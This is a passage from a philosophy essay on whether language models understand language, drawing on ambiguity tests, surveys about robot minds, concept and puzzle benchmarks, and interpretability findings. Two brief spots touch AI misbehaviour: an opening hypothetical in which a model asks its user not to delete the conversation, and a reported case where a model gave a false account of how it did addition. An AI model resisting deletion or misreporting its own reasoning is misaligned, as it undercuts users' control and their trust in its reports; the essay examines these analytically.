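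Congdon's second objection is that a model's quasi-beliefs are too unstable to deserve the name. He says they reverse as soon as someone tells the model to play a villain. He prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer", terms he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But an actor who plays a villain also says the opposite of what he thinks, and we don't conclude that he has no opinions. An appropriate scheme of interpretation has to allow for pretence. We could check, for example, whether the model still works out the right date in order to give the tenant a wrong one. Chalmers himself answers that models are consistent enough over a large range of topics for interpretation to begin, and that we can decline to attribute quasi-beliefs where models are inconsistent.

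These replies cover cases where the tenant wants to predict what the model will do. But suppose she is about to delete the conversation and the model asks her not to. The model has a quasi-desire for the conversation to continue, because we can easily interpret it as wanting that. But the vacuum cleaner has a quasi-desire to finish the floor, and nobody worries about switching it off. To find out whether deleting the conversation would harm the model, she has to ask whether it really wants anything.

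## One sense or two: tests for ambiguity and evidence on how people speak

Even people who adopt a word like "quasi-understands" will probably keep saying "understands" in everyday talk, both of the model and of each other, so we can still ask whether they mean the same thing each time. If we count senses by how many separate explanations a learner needs, "understands" has only one. But linguists have other tests, which depend on how particular sentences sound to competent speakers.

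### Sisters and ducks

The linguists Zwicky and Sadock begin *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975) by separating ambiguity from lack of specification. "They saw her duck" is ambiguous because it can report seeing a bird or a sudden movement. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" doesn't specify whether the sister is older or younger, but that doesn't give "sister" two senses.

Describing two kinds of case that a word fits doesn't show that the word is ambiguous, though Zwicky and Sadock complain that philosophers keep arguing this way. Unlike the model, the tenant has a flat and a landlord, but "understands" may apply regardless of such differences, as "sister" applies regardless of age.

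### It understands, but it doesn't understand

If a word has two senses, we should be able to affirm it in one sense and deny it in the other without contradicting ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity gives the example "That bank isn't a bank", which makes sense if we are pointing at the side of a river. It contrasts this with "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt", which is a contradiction even though an aunt can be on the mother's or the father's side.

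"Healthy" gives the same result as "bank" on this test. The entry notes that "dogs are healthy pets" can mean that dogs tend to be well or that they tend to keep their owners well. Someone whose wheezing old spaniel gets her out of the house twice a day could say that the dog is a healthy pet but isn't healthy. The test can therefore detect a derivative sense.

"The model understands the clause, but it doesn't understand it" sounds like a contradiction when said without extra stress. It sounds better if we stress the second "understand" or put "really" before it. But stress also makes "That man is tall, but he's not *tall*" acceptable, and the usual explanation is that we have changed the standard of height, not that "tall" has two senses. We can say the same of a person. A tenant who can explain every word of the clause but hasn't noticed that it lets her leave in June understands it, but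 doesn't *understand* it. The stressed sentence seems to be about how much someone understands, so it gives us no reason to think there is a separate sense for machines.

Zwicky and Sadock find the contradiction test especially useful when one sense is a narrower version of the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one, so a breeder can say "That dog isn't a dog, it's a bitch" without contradicting herself. "That lion isn't a lion, it's a lioness" is contradictory because "lion" has no sense that covers only males.

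"Understands" might, like "dog", have a broad sense and a narrow one. The broad sense could be answering questions about the clause as someone who understood it would. The narrow sense could also require whatever the critics think is missing. A critic could then say, like the breeder, that the model understands the clause but doesn't understand it. If people regularly said this without stressing a word or adding "really", that would be good evidence of two senses. English speakers don't seem to talk this way, but that is only an impression, which a survey could correct.

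### Making one verb do for two

Another test applies a single use of a word to two things. "Morton tossed down his lunch" may mean that he ate it fast or threw it on the floor. "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" can't mean that one man ate his lunch fast and the other threw his on the floor, except as a joke. By contrast, "Morton and Oliver have sisters" is fine if one sister is older and the other younger.

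Using one word in two senses at once can sound like a joke, as in "Barclays and the muddy side of the Thames are both banks" or "Simon is healthy, and so is his diet". "My solicitor and the door both understood the instruction" also sounds like a joke, but "My solicitor and the model both understood the clause" doesn't. This might suggest that "understood" has one sense for solicitors and models and another for doors.

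But the door sentence is funny for a different reason. Zwicky and Sadock describe a test, suggested to them by the philosopher Richmond Thomason, in which we say the sentence in full and see whether it still sounds odd. "Simon is healthy, and his diet is healthy" sounds fine, so the shorter version was odd because it used "healthy" only once for both. "My solicitor understood the instruction, and the door understood the instruction" is still funny, because hardly anyone would seriously claim that the door understood anything. The joke therefore doesn't show that "understands" has a second sense for doors, and it fits Searle's view that we only talk as if doors understood.

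The check isn't perfect. "Stan croaked, and then Ollie croaked" sounds odd even with the verb repeated if Stan imitated a frog and Ollie died. Zwicky and Sadock found that it sounds less odd if we first hear about Stan's animal impressions and Ollie's weak heart. But learning about the photocell doesn't make saying that the door understands sound any less like a joke.

The conjunction test also gives wrong results for figures of speech. "Grobman is a real genius, and so is Chomsky" can't be sarcastic about Grobman and sincere about Chomsky. If this proved ambiguity, "genius" would also have to mean "idiot". Metaphors would be even worse, because a sentence can be used metaphorically in unlimited ways. The test would therefore give infinitely many meanings to any sentence that could be a metaphor.

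Zwicky and Sadock explain these cases by how conversation works. Someone who speaks figuratively wants the listener to notice, and a listener who has noticed expects the speaker to continue figuratively. So a literal statement can lead into a figurative one, but it is hard to go back. "Astorville has about a million people in it, and so does Penntown" works if Astorville is a large city and Penntown is a crowded village, but not if Astorville is the village and Penntown the city.

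Cappelen and Dever's example "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude" mentions the person first, and in that order a figurative "answered" could go unnoticed. A better test puts the model first, as in "The model understood the clause, and so did my solicitor." That still sounds normal, whereas "The lawn is thirsty, and so am I" sounds like a joke. "My solicitor and the model both understood the clause" is stricter, because if "understood" were figurative for the model, a listener would have to take a single verb both literally and figuratively. People who hear nothing odd in these sentences are probably not using "understood" of the model as a figure of speech.

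Speakers could still be using "understands" in two senses. "Dog" has a broad sense that covers both sexes and a narrow one that covers only males, yet "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" sounds fine even if I saw a male and Harold saw a female, because we both saw dogs in the broad sense. Zwicky and Sadock conclude that tests of this kind can't detect two senses when the narrow one implies the broad one. If "understands" has a broad sense that covers anything that answers well, the solicitor understands the clause in that sense too. The sentence about him and the model would then sound fine even if "understands" also had a narrow sense that applied only to people.

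The test does provide evidence against a derivative sense like that of "healthy" in "a healthy diet". If "the model understood" meant only that the model had learned from people who understand, or that it helps people to understand, then using one "understood" for both the solicitor and the model should sound odd, as using one "healthy" for both Simon and his diet does. But the sentence about the solicitor and the model doesn't sound odd.

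These results depend on how sentences sound to people, and a person's theory can affect that. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that it would be a poor joke to say that the tide, hopes and the average age of death were all rising. He thought it just as poor a joke to say that both minds and bodies exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers have scorned his judgment of such sentences. Similarly, someone convinced that machines can't understand may hear a joke in a sentence that the tenant hears as a plain report. Small changes in wording also affect how a sentence sounds. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd, but "still thought provoking although yellowed with age" doesn't.

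### Uncles in Croatian

In 1977, the philosopher Saul Kripke suggested testing whether a word is ambiguous by asking if we would be surprised to find another language with a different word for each supposed sense. This wouldn't surprise us for "bank", and French does have *banque* for the business and *rive* for the side of a river. Kripke added that we can also check actual languages, and if none of them has two words, that is evidence that the English word has a single sense.

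English already has a separate word for one use of "healthy", since "wholesome" suits the diet but not the patient who has recovered. We also wouldn't be very surprised to find a language with a special verb for what machines do with questions. By Kripke's test, "understands" might therefore have two senses.

But a language can have two words where English has one word with one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Croatian, which calls a father's brother a *stric* and a mother's brother an *ujak*. "Uncle" isn't ambiguous, because one definition covers both men. A closer comparison is German, in which people *essen* and animals *fressen*. English uses "eat" for both, in the same sense. A separate verb for machine understanding might likewise show only what kind of thing was doing the understanding.

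Kripke's test can also miss a derivative sense. Aristotle's Greek used the same word for a healthy body and a healthy diet, as English does, because the word extends easily from one to the other. The test is designed for meanings that share a word by accident, and nobody thinks it is an accident that we use "understand" for both people and machines.

Kripke also warned that positing ambiguities is "the lazy man's approach in philosophy", because it lets anyone escape a counterexample. Someone who believes that no machine can understand might see a model explain the clause and correct mistakes about it. He can save his view by saying that the model understands "in another sense". He might be right, but Kripke would want a compelling reason to believe in the second sense beyond its usefulness in the argument. The words speakers choose when they have alternatives might provide such a reason.

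### Jimmy, Timmy and the green box

People may use mental words for machines only because they lack better ones. Philosophers have tested this idea with a story about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. An experimenter tells Jimmy to put a box of a certain colour in front of a door, and it does. In a 2010 study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, people with little or no training in philosophy tended to say that Jimmy saw red.

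In their 2014 chapter *You, Robot*, Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that these people only wanted to say that the robot had processed information about the colour. They asked participants to choose from a list of statements that included "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". Other participants read the same story about Timmy, an ordinary student. Only 7 of 25 people (28%) chose "saw" for the robot, compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for the student.

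These numbers seem to support the suspicion, but the result for Timmy is strange. He could hardly have picked out the green box without seeing it, yet 43% of participants didn't say he saw green, and only half said he detected it. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, argues that the list of options skewed the answers. Some options mentioned "green" and others "the green box", and people who thought "detected" and "saw" meant the same may have ticked only the first.

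He ran four more experiments, with 90, 100, 85 and 127 participants. In the first, which kept nearly the same list, 42% said that Jimmy saw the colour, and 67.5% said that Timmy did. When he changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half chose it for the robot. The share rose again when he put "saw" at the top of the list. In the last experiment he removed "detected", and a clear majority chose "saw", although they could have said only that Jimmy "located" or "identified" the box.

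Many people, then, will say that a robot sees even when they have another word for what it does. But participants could tick several statements, so we don't know which they thought was the best description. A large minority also never ticked "saw" for the robot. Seeing may be an easier case than understanding a lease, because the robot has a camera and the colour is in front of it, while understanding has no equally obvious organ.

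People might also speak this way without much thought. Fiala, Arico and Nichols think that we attribute mental states to robots through the same two processes we use for everything else. As Sytsma describes their account, a quick process picks out things that have faces, respond to us or move in certain ways, and inclines us to attribute all sorts of mental states to them. Slower reasoning can then overrule it. To encourage slower reasoning, Sytsma and Machery gave some participants tricky puzzles before the story and gave others a hard-to-read copy of the story. Most of those who solved at least one puzzle, and most of those with the hard-to-read copy, still said that Jimmy saw the colour.

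### "Knew" in quotation marks

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave people a more direct way to say that they weren't speaking literally. Their 513 participants read about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a human being, a group or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or didn't. Participants attributed similar mental states to all three. Stuart and Kneer then tested whether people meant that the robot really knew about the risk or only that it "knew", in quotation marks. People were unwilling to say only that it "knew".

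This is better evidence than the robot and the boxes, because it is about knowledge and because participants could say that they were speaking loosely. It suggests that attributions of knowledge to robots are less likely to be merely metaphorical. But it doesn't rule out a derivative sense, since people wouldn't put "healthy" in quotation marks when describing a diet either.

The participants' judgements of blame also conflicted with the view of most philosophers that it makes no sense to blame a robot. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human being. Oddly, they were less willing to blame it when the harm actually happened. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense the danger of letting the humans responsible escape blame. If so, the tenant might well blame the model for a wrong date, though perhaps less readily if the mistake had cost her a month's rent.

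Other studies that Stuart and Kneer review show that people's answers depend heavily on the question. In research by Banks, about 60% of people asked directly said that a particular robot didn't have a mind. Yet when the robot and a human behaved alike and gave the same social cues, people credited them equally with mental states. De Graaf and Malle found that people explained a robot's behaviour in the same kinds of terms as a person's and were comfortable attributing beliefs and knowledge to it, but mentioned its wants and needs less often. Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people accept that a machine can make art while denying that it is an artist or has artistic intentions.

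People therefore don't seem to apply a single opinion about machine minds to every mental word. Someone can say that a robot knows something and also that it has no mind, much as someone can put the vowel u at the dark end of the row and then say that it isn't really darker. The person talking about the robot may be inconsistent, or she may associate feelings and wishes with "mind" but not with "knows". So if she says that a model understands something but denies that it has a mind, we can't infer that she is using "understands" in a special sense.

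Researchers have often said that people can credit a robot with knowledge without believing that the knowledge is real. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, doubts that this makes sense on a plausible account of what it is to attribute a state and to be committed to its reality. He compares people's attitudes to robots with the positions philosophers take on scientific theories, which suggests one way people might avoid that commitment. A physicist can use talk of electrons to predict the result of an experiment without deciding whether electrons exist, and the tenant could use talk of understanding in a similar way. But the physicist can explain that he is doing this, and we would need some sign of the same caution in the tenant before we said that she was doing it too.

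Written English provides another kind of evidence. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined news articles and the abstracts of long papers from the same year of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. They found anthropomorphic language in 74% of the abstracts. The people who wrote those abstracts presumably know how language models work, so ignorance can't explain all such language. But the count includes many expressions besides "understands", and it depends on which ones the researchers class as anthropomorphic. We also can't learn from it whether an author would take the word back if a colleague questioned it.

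### What would make people take it back

Nearly all of the experiments use short written stories about robots, and most predate today's chatbots. People who talk to a model every day may now be more willing to say that it understands, or more cautious about saying so. Even if 90% of people in a new survey said that models understand, we couldn't tell from that result whether their opinion of models had changed or only their use of the word. Turing expected the two to change together.

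We would learn more by finding out what makes people withdraw the word. Researchers could tell participants that a model had correctly answered the tenant's question about June, then tell some of them that it had found her exact question in a stored list and others that it had worked out the answer but had no feelings. If only the first group stopped saying that the model understood, then "understands", as they use it, would require more than a right answer but wouldn't require feelings. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a human adviser. If people withdrew the word for the same reasons in both cases, that would be good evidence that it has one sense. If the stored list made them withdraw it from the adviser but not from the model, that would suggest that they expect less of machines and use the word in a weaker sense for them.

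An experiment like this could show what people require of something before they say that it understands, but not whether the tenant's model meets that requirement. Participants rely on the researchers' description of how a model reached its answer. To find out whether the tenant's model worked out her date or repeated something it had stored, we would have to test the model and examine the calculations behind its answer.

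## Which similarities hold between language models and people

Researchers have done both for other tasks, and their results help show how far language models resemble people. This matters most to those who think that "understands" applies to models by similarity. Since everything resembles everything else in some respect, they have to show that models resemble people in the respects that count. Researchers have looked for similarities in what models can do, in their concepts and in their inner workings.

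The case from performance is much stronger than it was a few years ago. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and on professional exams. These models also reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell from a typed conversation whether the other party is a person. But a model and a person with the same score may have made different mistakes, and models often fail where people wouldn't.

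### Explaining a rhyme and writing one

A few questions are enough for a teacher to test whether a pupil understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that models may not misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

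They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives 1 for everything that counts as a correct use under that interpretation and 0 for everything else. The right interpretation is f\*. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if this holds for every interpretation f that a person might have:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. But if a model can have interpretations that no person would have, it might answer all of these questions correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages that were supposedly only façades.

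Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested them on the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time both when producing an example of a concept and when editing one. When they had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time (a reported failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

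These tasks are much like the ones we would use to check that the tenant understands her clause. We expect a person who can explain the clause to manage the other tasks too, but given these results, we couldn't expect the same of the models of 2024 and early 2025.

It is less clear that the models failed in ways that people don't. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study didn't give the same tasks to people. Students often memorise a definition for an exam and can't apply it, and other people can give examples of a concept they can't define. Mancoridis and colleagues judged only informally that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes. The post also halves all the failure rates to undo the study's scaling, although the paper describes scaling only the rate for recognising examples. Even so,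 the post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored 0.03. This suggests that some of the inconsistency was a weakness of particular models and that developers might be able to remove it.

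### Grid puzzles for newer models

The closest check on models of 2026 uses puzzles instead of words. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. AI systems struggled with these puzzles for several years, but the best models now solve nearly all of the original set. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. They had five models write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs followed it, make up a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from a second grid to a possible first one.

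The models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of 400 puzzles in the ordinary way. They passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Kimi K2.5 had the worst ordinary score but did about as well as Claude on the five tests together, so the ordinary score is a poor guide to performance on the other tests.

Some of this drop is expected simply because the model has to pass several tests. If it passed each test 90% of the time, and its failures were unrelated, it would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test once, and tested it five more times in two ways. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when the five tests were different, and in 20.2% when a single test was repeated. Most of these failures would therefore have occurred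 without changing the task, because the model was somewhat unreliable at everything and only a little more so when it had to use the rule in a new way.

Another result from Beger and colleagues does not by itself show that models are unlike people. When a model had written a correct program but got one of the other tests wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, just as an accountant's correct formula will disagree with a result the accountant got by misapplying it. To compare models with people, we need to know how often people who can state a rule go on to break it.

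Beger and colleagues made 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. They kept a puzzle only if at least one colleague who hadn't written it could solve it in the ordinary way, but they didn't formally test people on the five tests. They ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to save money, and developers have since released stronger models. The gap between stating a rule and using it therefore persists in some models of 2026, but we don't know how much of it would remain in a current model run with more reasoning effort.

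Evidence from the game Minecraft suggests that the gap is closing. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could make discoveries in the game and use them. It reported that the best models are rapidly getting better at applying what they know, and that their trouble now lies more in working out what they need to find out.

Models do very badly at some visual tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 17 kinds of task, such as counting separate regions in a picture or following a chain of arrows, with five examples of each. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 9 of the 85 right, and Claude Fable 5 got 3. The exact scores are unreliable with only three people and five examples per task, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. A model might explain the tenant's lease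 perfectly and still fail to follow the arrows on her building's fire-escape plan.

These findings are a problem for Cappelen and Dever, who argue that one mental feature brings others with it. If a model can define a concept but not use it, we can't infer from its good answers that it has everything a person who gave them would have. They could reply that an unreliable knower still knows something. Uneven abilities are less of a problem for the family view, which doesn't require every member to have the same ones. The findings don't affect Searle's view, because he assumed that the man in the room gave perfect answers. Nor do they show that "understands" has a derivative sense. When we say that GPT-4o didn't understand the ABAB rhyme scheme because it couldn't write in it, we are applying the same standard we apply to people.

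### What "red" can be without sight

A person who knows what "lemon" means usually knows how a lemon looks and tastes and what it is like to squeeze one. A model trained only on text has at most processed descriptions of these things. To measure how much difference this makes, researchers can ask a model to rate words and compare its ratings with people's. Psychologists have already collected human ratings of thousands of words, for example on how strongly we experience something by touch, how much we use our hands with it, or how pleasant it is.

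*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an early version of a study that Xu and colleagues published in 2025, compared language models with people on 4,442 words, using the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, two large sets of human ratings. It reports that some features of human concepts, such as emotion, seem to be learnable from language alone. But models that had learned only from language had noticeably poorer knowledge of the senses and movement.

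The differences between models and people seem to extend to abstract words. When people list what comes to mind for an abstract word, they mention bodily feelings, emotions and dealings with others as well as ideas. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two such experiments with 21 models and finds a large and consistent gap between their answers and people's. It also finds features inside some of the models that correspond to the senses, inner states and social life. So a model may contain some of this information but leave it out of answers where a person would include it.

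Colour is a harder test because it seems to be a matter of sight alone. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on text still recover part of the structure of perceived colour. A network could place "orange" closer to "red" than to "blue", for instance, because people write about orange and red things in similar ways. The similarity is in how the colours are arranged relative to one another. We couldn't use that arrangement to teach anyone which colour is which, and a model that has only read about leaves can't pick out the red ones.

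Like a language model, a person blind from birth has to learn about colour from what others say. In 2021, the psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues compared blind and sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they explained why in similar ways. The blind participants had worked out what colours are for, and when a thing's colour depends on its kind, even where they hadn't learned the particular colours.

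There is a good deal to know about red besides how it looks. A blind woman who says that stop signs are red says the same thing about them as a sighted driver does, though she has to rely on others to check it. She understands the word less fully in one respect, but nobody thinks we need a derivative sense of "understands" to say that she understands it. So lacking a sense such as sight can't by itself make "understands" derivative when we apply it to a model.

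The comparison has limits because a blind person has four other senses. She knows what it is to perceive a quality, and can suppose that red is something like warmth or a high note. A model that has learned only from text has no such experience to compare colour with. Many current models also learn from images, and they differ from a blind person in the opposite way, since they can sort photographs of leaves but have never touched a leaf. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough for concepts like ours, and that adding more senses may not bring models steadily closer to people.

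The sensory gap hardly matters for the tenant's purposes. People, too, learn words like "notice", "month" and "landlord" largely by talking. The argument that a model doesn't understand "lemon" because it has never tasted one is therefore much weaker when applied to "two months' written notice". Defenders of the family view can accept that the case for understanding varies from word to word, and so can anyone who thinks that models have partial understanding in the direct sense. This variation is more awkward for critics who argue that models understand nothing because they lack one particular ingredient.

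### A bridge inside the network

When two people give the same answer, we normally assume they reached it in similar ways. We can't assume this of a person and a model, but researchers can examine the model's network. Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, claims that a language model contains only statistical relations among words, because that is how its developers designed and trained it. He asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more, and it answered that they weigh the same. A web search gave him thousands of results for the familiar riddle, which compares a pound of each, and only one for his version. He concluded that the familiar wording had controlled the answer.

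That may be the right explanation of this mistake. But Roitblat's general claim rests on what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it relies on inferring what a network contains from how it was trained. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) collect results from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, citing Wittgenstein's remark that understanding consists in "seeing connections". They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the network connects.

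*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. At each stage of its work, a network holds a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a vector **a**. Many researchers think that a feature, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge, corresponds to a direction **d** in the space of such vectors. If **d** has length 1, the strength of the feature is

**a** · **d** = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

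A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If two features lie 88° apart, full activation of one registers on the other at a strength of only cos 88°, about 0.03. A network can therefore hold many more features than there are numbers in its list, with a little interference between them. As a result, researchers usually can't find a feature by looking at one number, so they train a second network to separate the features. Researchers still debate how reliably this works.

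Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method in 2024 on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. That might still have been a coincidence that the model made no use of, so they intervened. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore helps to cause what the model says. (Whether it is *about* the bridge, as a thought is, belongs with the question of what models mean.)

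The second tier is *state-of-the-world understanding*, which connects features with each other as facts connect things in the world. In a simplified picture, when the bridge feature is active, connections learned in training activate a second feature, for being in San Francisco. The model can then use this fact to answer many different questions without having stored an answer to each.

*Principled understanding*, the third, replaces a stock of separate facts with a rule that yields them all. A researcher stumbled on the best-known evidence for it after he forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. For a long time the network had only memorised its examples, and then it suddenly became good at new ones. People now call this grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that had learned in this way to add numbers on a kind of clock face with 113 hours.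 It had turned each number into an angle and was combining the angles by rules such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network thus used one method for every sum. But it did only such sums, so this result doesn't show that a language model follows a principle when it reads a lease.

Beckmann and Queloz think that a model that can work at these levels also relies on memorised passages and shallow cues, and that the mechanism behind its answers varies from task to task. This leaves room for Roitblat's feathers. It also explains why it is hard to say in general whether models understand, since one answer may come from a rule and the next from a familiar phrase.

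Their evidence counts heavily against the picture of a language model as a Blockhead, which only looks up stored replies. It helps functionalists, who need something between question and answer that plays the part of a concept or a belief. Beckmann and Queloz go further and say that some of these inner structures justify talk of understanding that isn't metaphorical. That conclusion depends largely on their starting point. A library catalogue also connects many descriptions of the bridge with one entry, and that entry with San Francisco, but it doesn't understand anything. The network does much more than a catalogue, because it uses its connections to process sentences that nobody wrote before. But Searle could say that *grasping* a connection takes more than containing and using one, and that the clerk with his binders would be multiplying the same vectors without ever hearing of a bridge.

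### Two ways to add

Schoolchildren learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the units, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of their models did this sum. One set of pathways estimated how large the answer was, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do.

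Roitblat had already argued that models don't carry digits when adding. He noticed that smaller models often get some digits of a sum right and others wrong, which we wouldn't expect from someone following the schoolbook method. He suspected that larger models had simply memorised more sums. The Anthropic finding supports his claim about carrying but not his suspicion about memorising, since estimating the size of the answer and working out its last digit is a way of calculating it.

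People use shortcuts too. To add 36 and 59, many of us would add 36 and 60 and take away 1, and an experienced shopkeeper may not be able to say how he got the answer. We still say that these people can add, whether or not they carry digits. So if adding means reliably getting sums right by a method that works for new sums, the model adds in the direct sense. If "adds" worked more like "gold", which applies only to things with the same inner makeup, we might require the same inner process in each case, but then many people wouldn't count as adding either.

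The mismatch between the model's method and its description matters more. The model probably described the method taught in school because that is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from. A person's account of her own thinking can be wrong in a similar way, but we usually have some reason to trust it. With a model, we can't treat the explanation as evidence of what produced the answer. We can still test the model by asking for an explanation of the clause, because a correct reason why the end of April matters is correct whatever happened in the network. But if the tenant asks the model *how* it arrived at April, an answer that it counted back two months from the end of June doesn't show that it did.

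Such a trace would be useful for her lease. Researchers could look for a feature that responds to notice periods in differently worded contracts, then suppress it to see whether the model gets the date wrong. Millière and Buckner describe similar experiments with grammar, in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's inner states made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects. If the model's answer about June depended on a general feature of this kind, we could be more confident that it would handle a reworded clause. We could then say whether it had worked out the date or repeated something. But anyone who thinks that understanding also requires consciousness, or a place in a shared practice, would be no closer to agreeing that the model understood.

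### The lease and the life around it

Critics often accept these similarities but say that they leave out what matters. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Durt distinguishes two things that people call context: the text around a word, which he calls *co-text*, and the situation in which people use the word, including what they are doing, want, feel and already share with each other. According to Durt, a model works only with co-text. It can tell a flying bat from a cricket bat by the neighbouring words. The tenant, however, reads her clause as someone who lives in the flat, wants to leave it and would have to pay for a mistake.

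Durt thinks this wider context comes first. A baby understands something of what the people around her are doing before she knows any words. When she learns "cat", she has already met the animal, so a single example may be enough, whereas a model needs an enormous amount of text. Later she can learn new words from a dictionary, but only because she already understands the words in the definitions. To the man in Searle's Chinese room, a Chinese definition would be just another string of symbols. Durt concludes that models don't understand language, and that it is better to ask how far their processing of co-text can make up for the context they lack. He thinks it can do so remarkably well, because people wrote the training texts in real situations and left traces of those situations in them.

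In an earlier paper, *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs explain the models' success in the same way. They asked GPT-3 whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences, and its reply described feeling more anxious since the start of the pandemic and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The reply reads like a real person's survey response, but nobody had had these experiences. Durt and colleagues conclude that models write as they do because human language is full of patterns that can be rearranged to make new sense, not because models are like us.

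If Durt and colleagues are right, a model's answers resemble a person's because the model reproduces patterns in human writing, not because it works like a person inside. This would support the view that we only talk as if models understood. But their account fits the report of anxiety better than the answer about the lease. The report was false, and rearranging other people's words could not have made it true of GPT-3. The date in the lease answer was right, and the model can produce the right date for a lease that nobody has written about. The results on inner features also blur the line between reproducing human writing and working like a person, because a network might reproduce those patterns by developing something like our concepts. Durt and colleagues wrote about models of the GPT-3 period, before much of this evidence existed.

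It also matters which context is missing. Suppose the tenant posts her lease and her question to a solicitor she has never met. He doesn't know her flat or her landlord either, and he doesn't care whether she leaves. If this is the context the model lacks, he lacks it too, yet he still understands the clause. But he has paid rent, missed deadlines and quarrelled with people about money, and he draws on that experience when he reads the lease. If she mentions that the landlord is her uncle, he may guess that a formal letter could cause offence and suggest that she phone first.

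A model may suggest it too, since people have written a great deal about awkward families. Durt would say that the model is again making up for a life it hasn't had. That may be true, but the lack of such a life concerns how the model came by its ability, and we would need another argument to show that it doesn't have the ability. The lack of experience should show in its answers about things people haven't written about. A solicitor who has visited the street might know that letters there often go astray, and perhaps nobody has ever written that down.

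Durt, like Searle with his robot, doesn't think that cameras and limbs would change anything, because their data would only be more co-text. This seems too quick, since we could equally say that a brain receives only nerve signals, and that it makes no difference to the brain whether they come from a real cat or a perfect illusion of one. If nerve signals can connect a child to her surroundings, Durt needs to explain why camera signals could never do so for a machine that moved about and learned from what happened. He might say that the child also has needs and shares a life with others. But then the machine would fall short because it lacked those things, whether or not its inputs were text.

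Unlike current models, the tenant has a body that can be hurt, things to lose and a life with other people, and no finding about performance or features removes these differences. How much they matter depends on what someone already means by "understands". Fenoglio can treat them as decisive. A functionalist who thinks that understanding a clause consists in using it correctly can accept all of them and say that they explain only why the tenant cares about the end of June.

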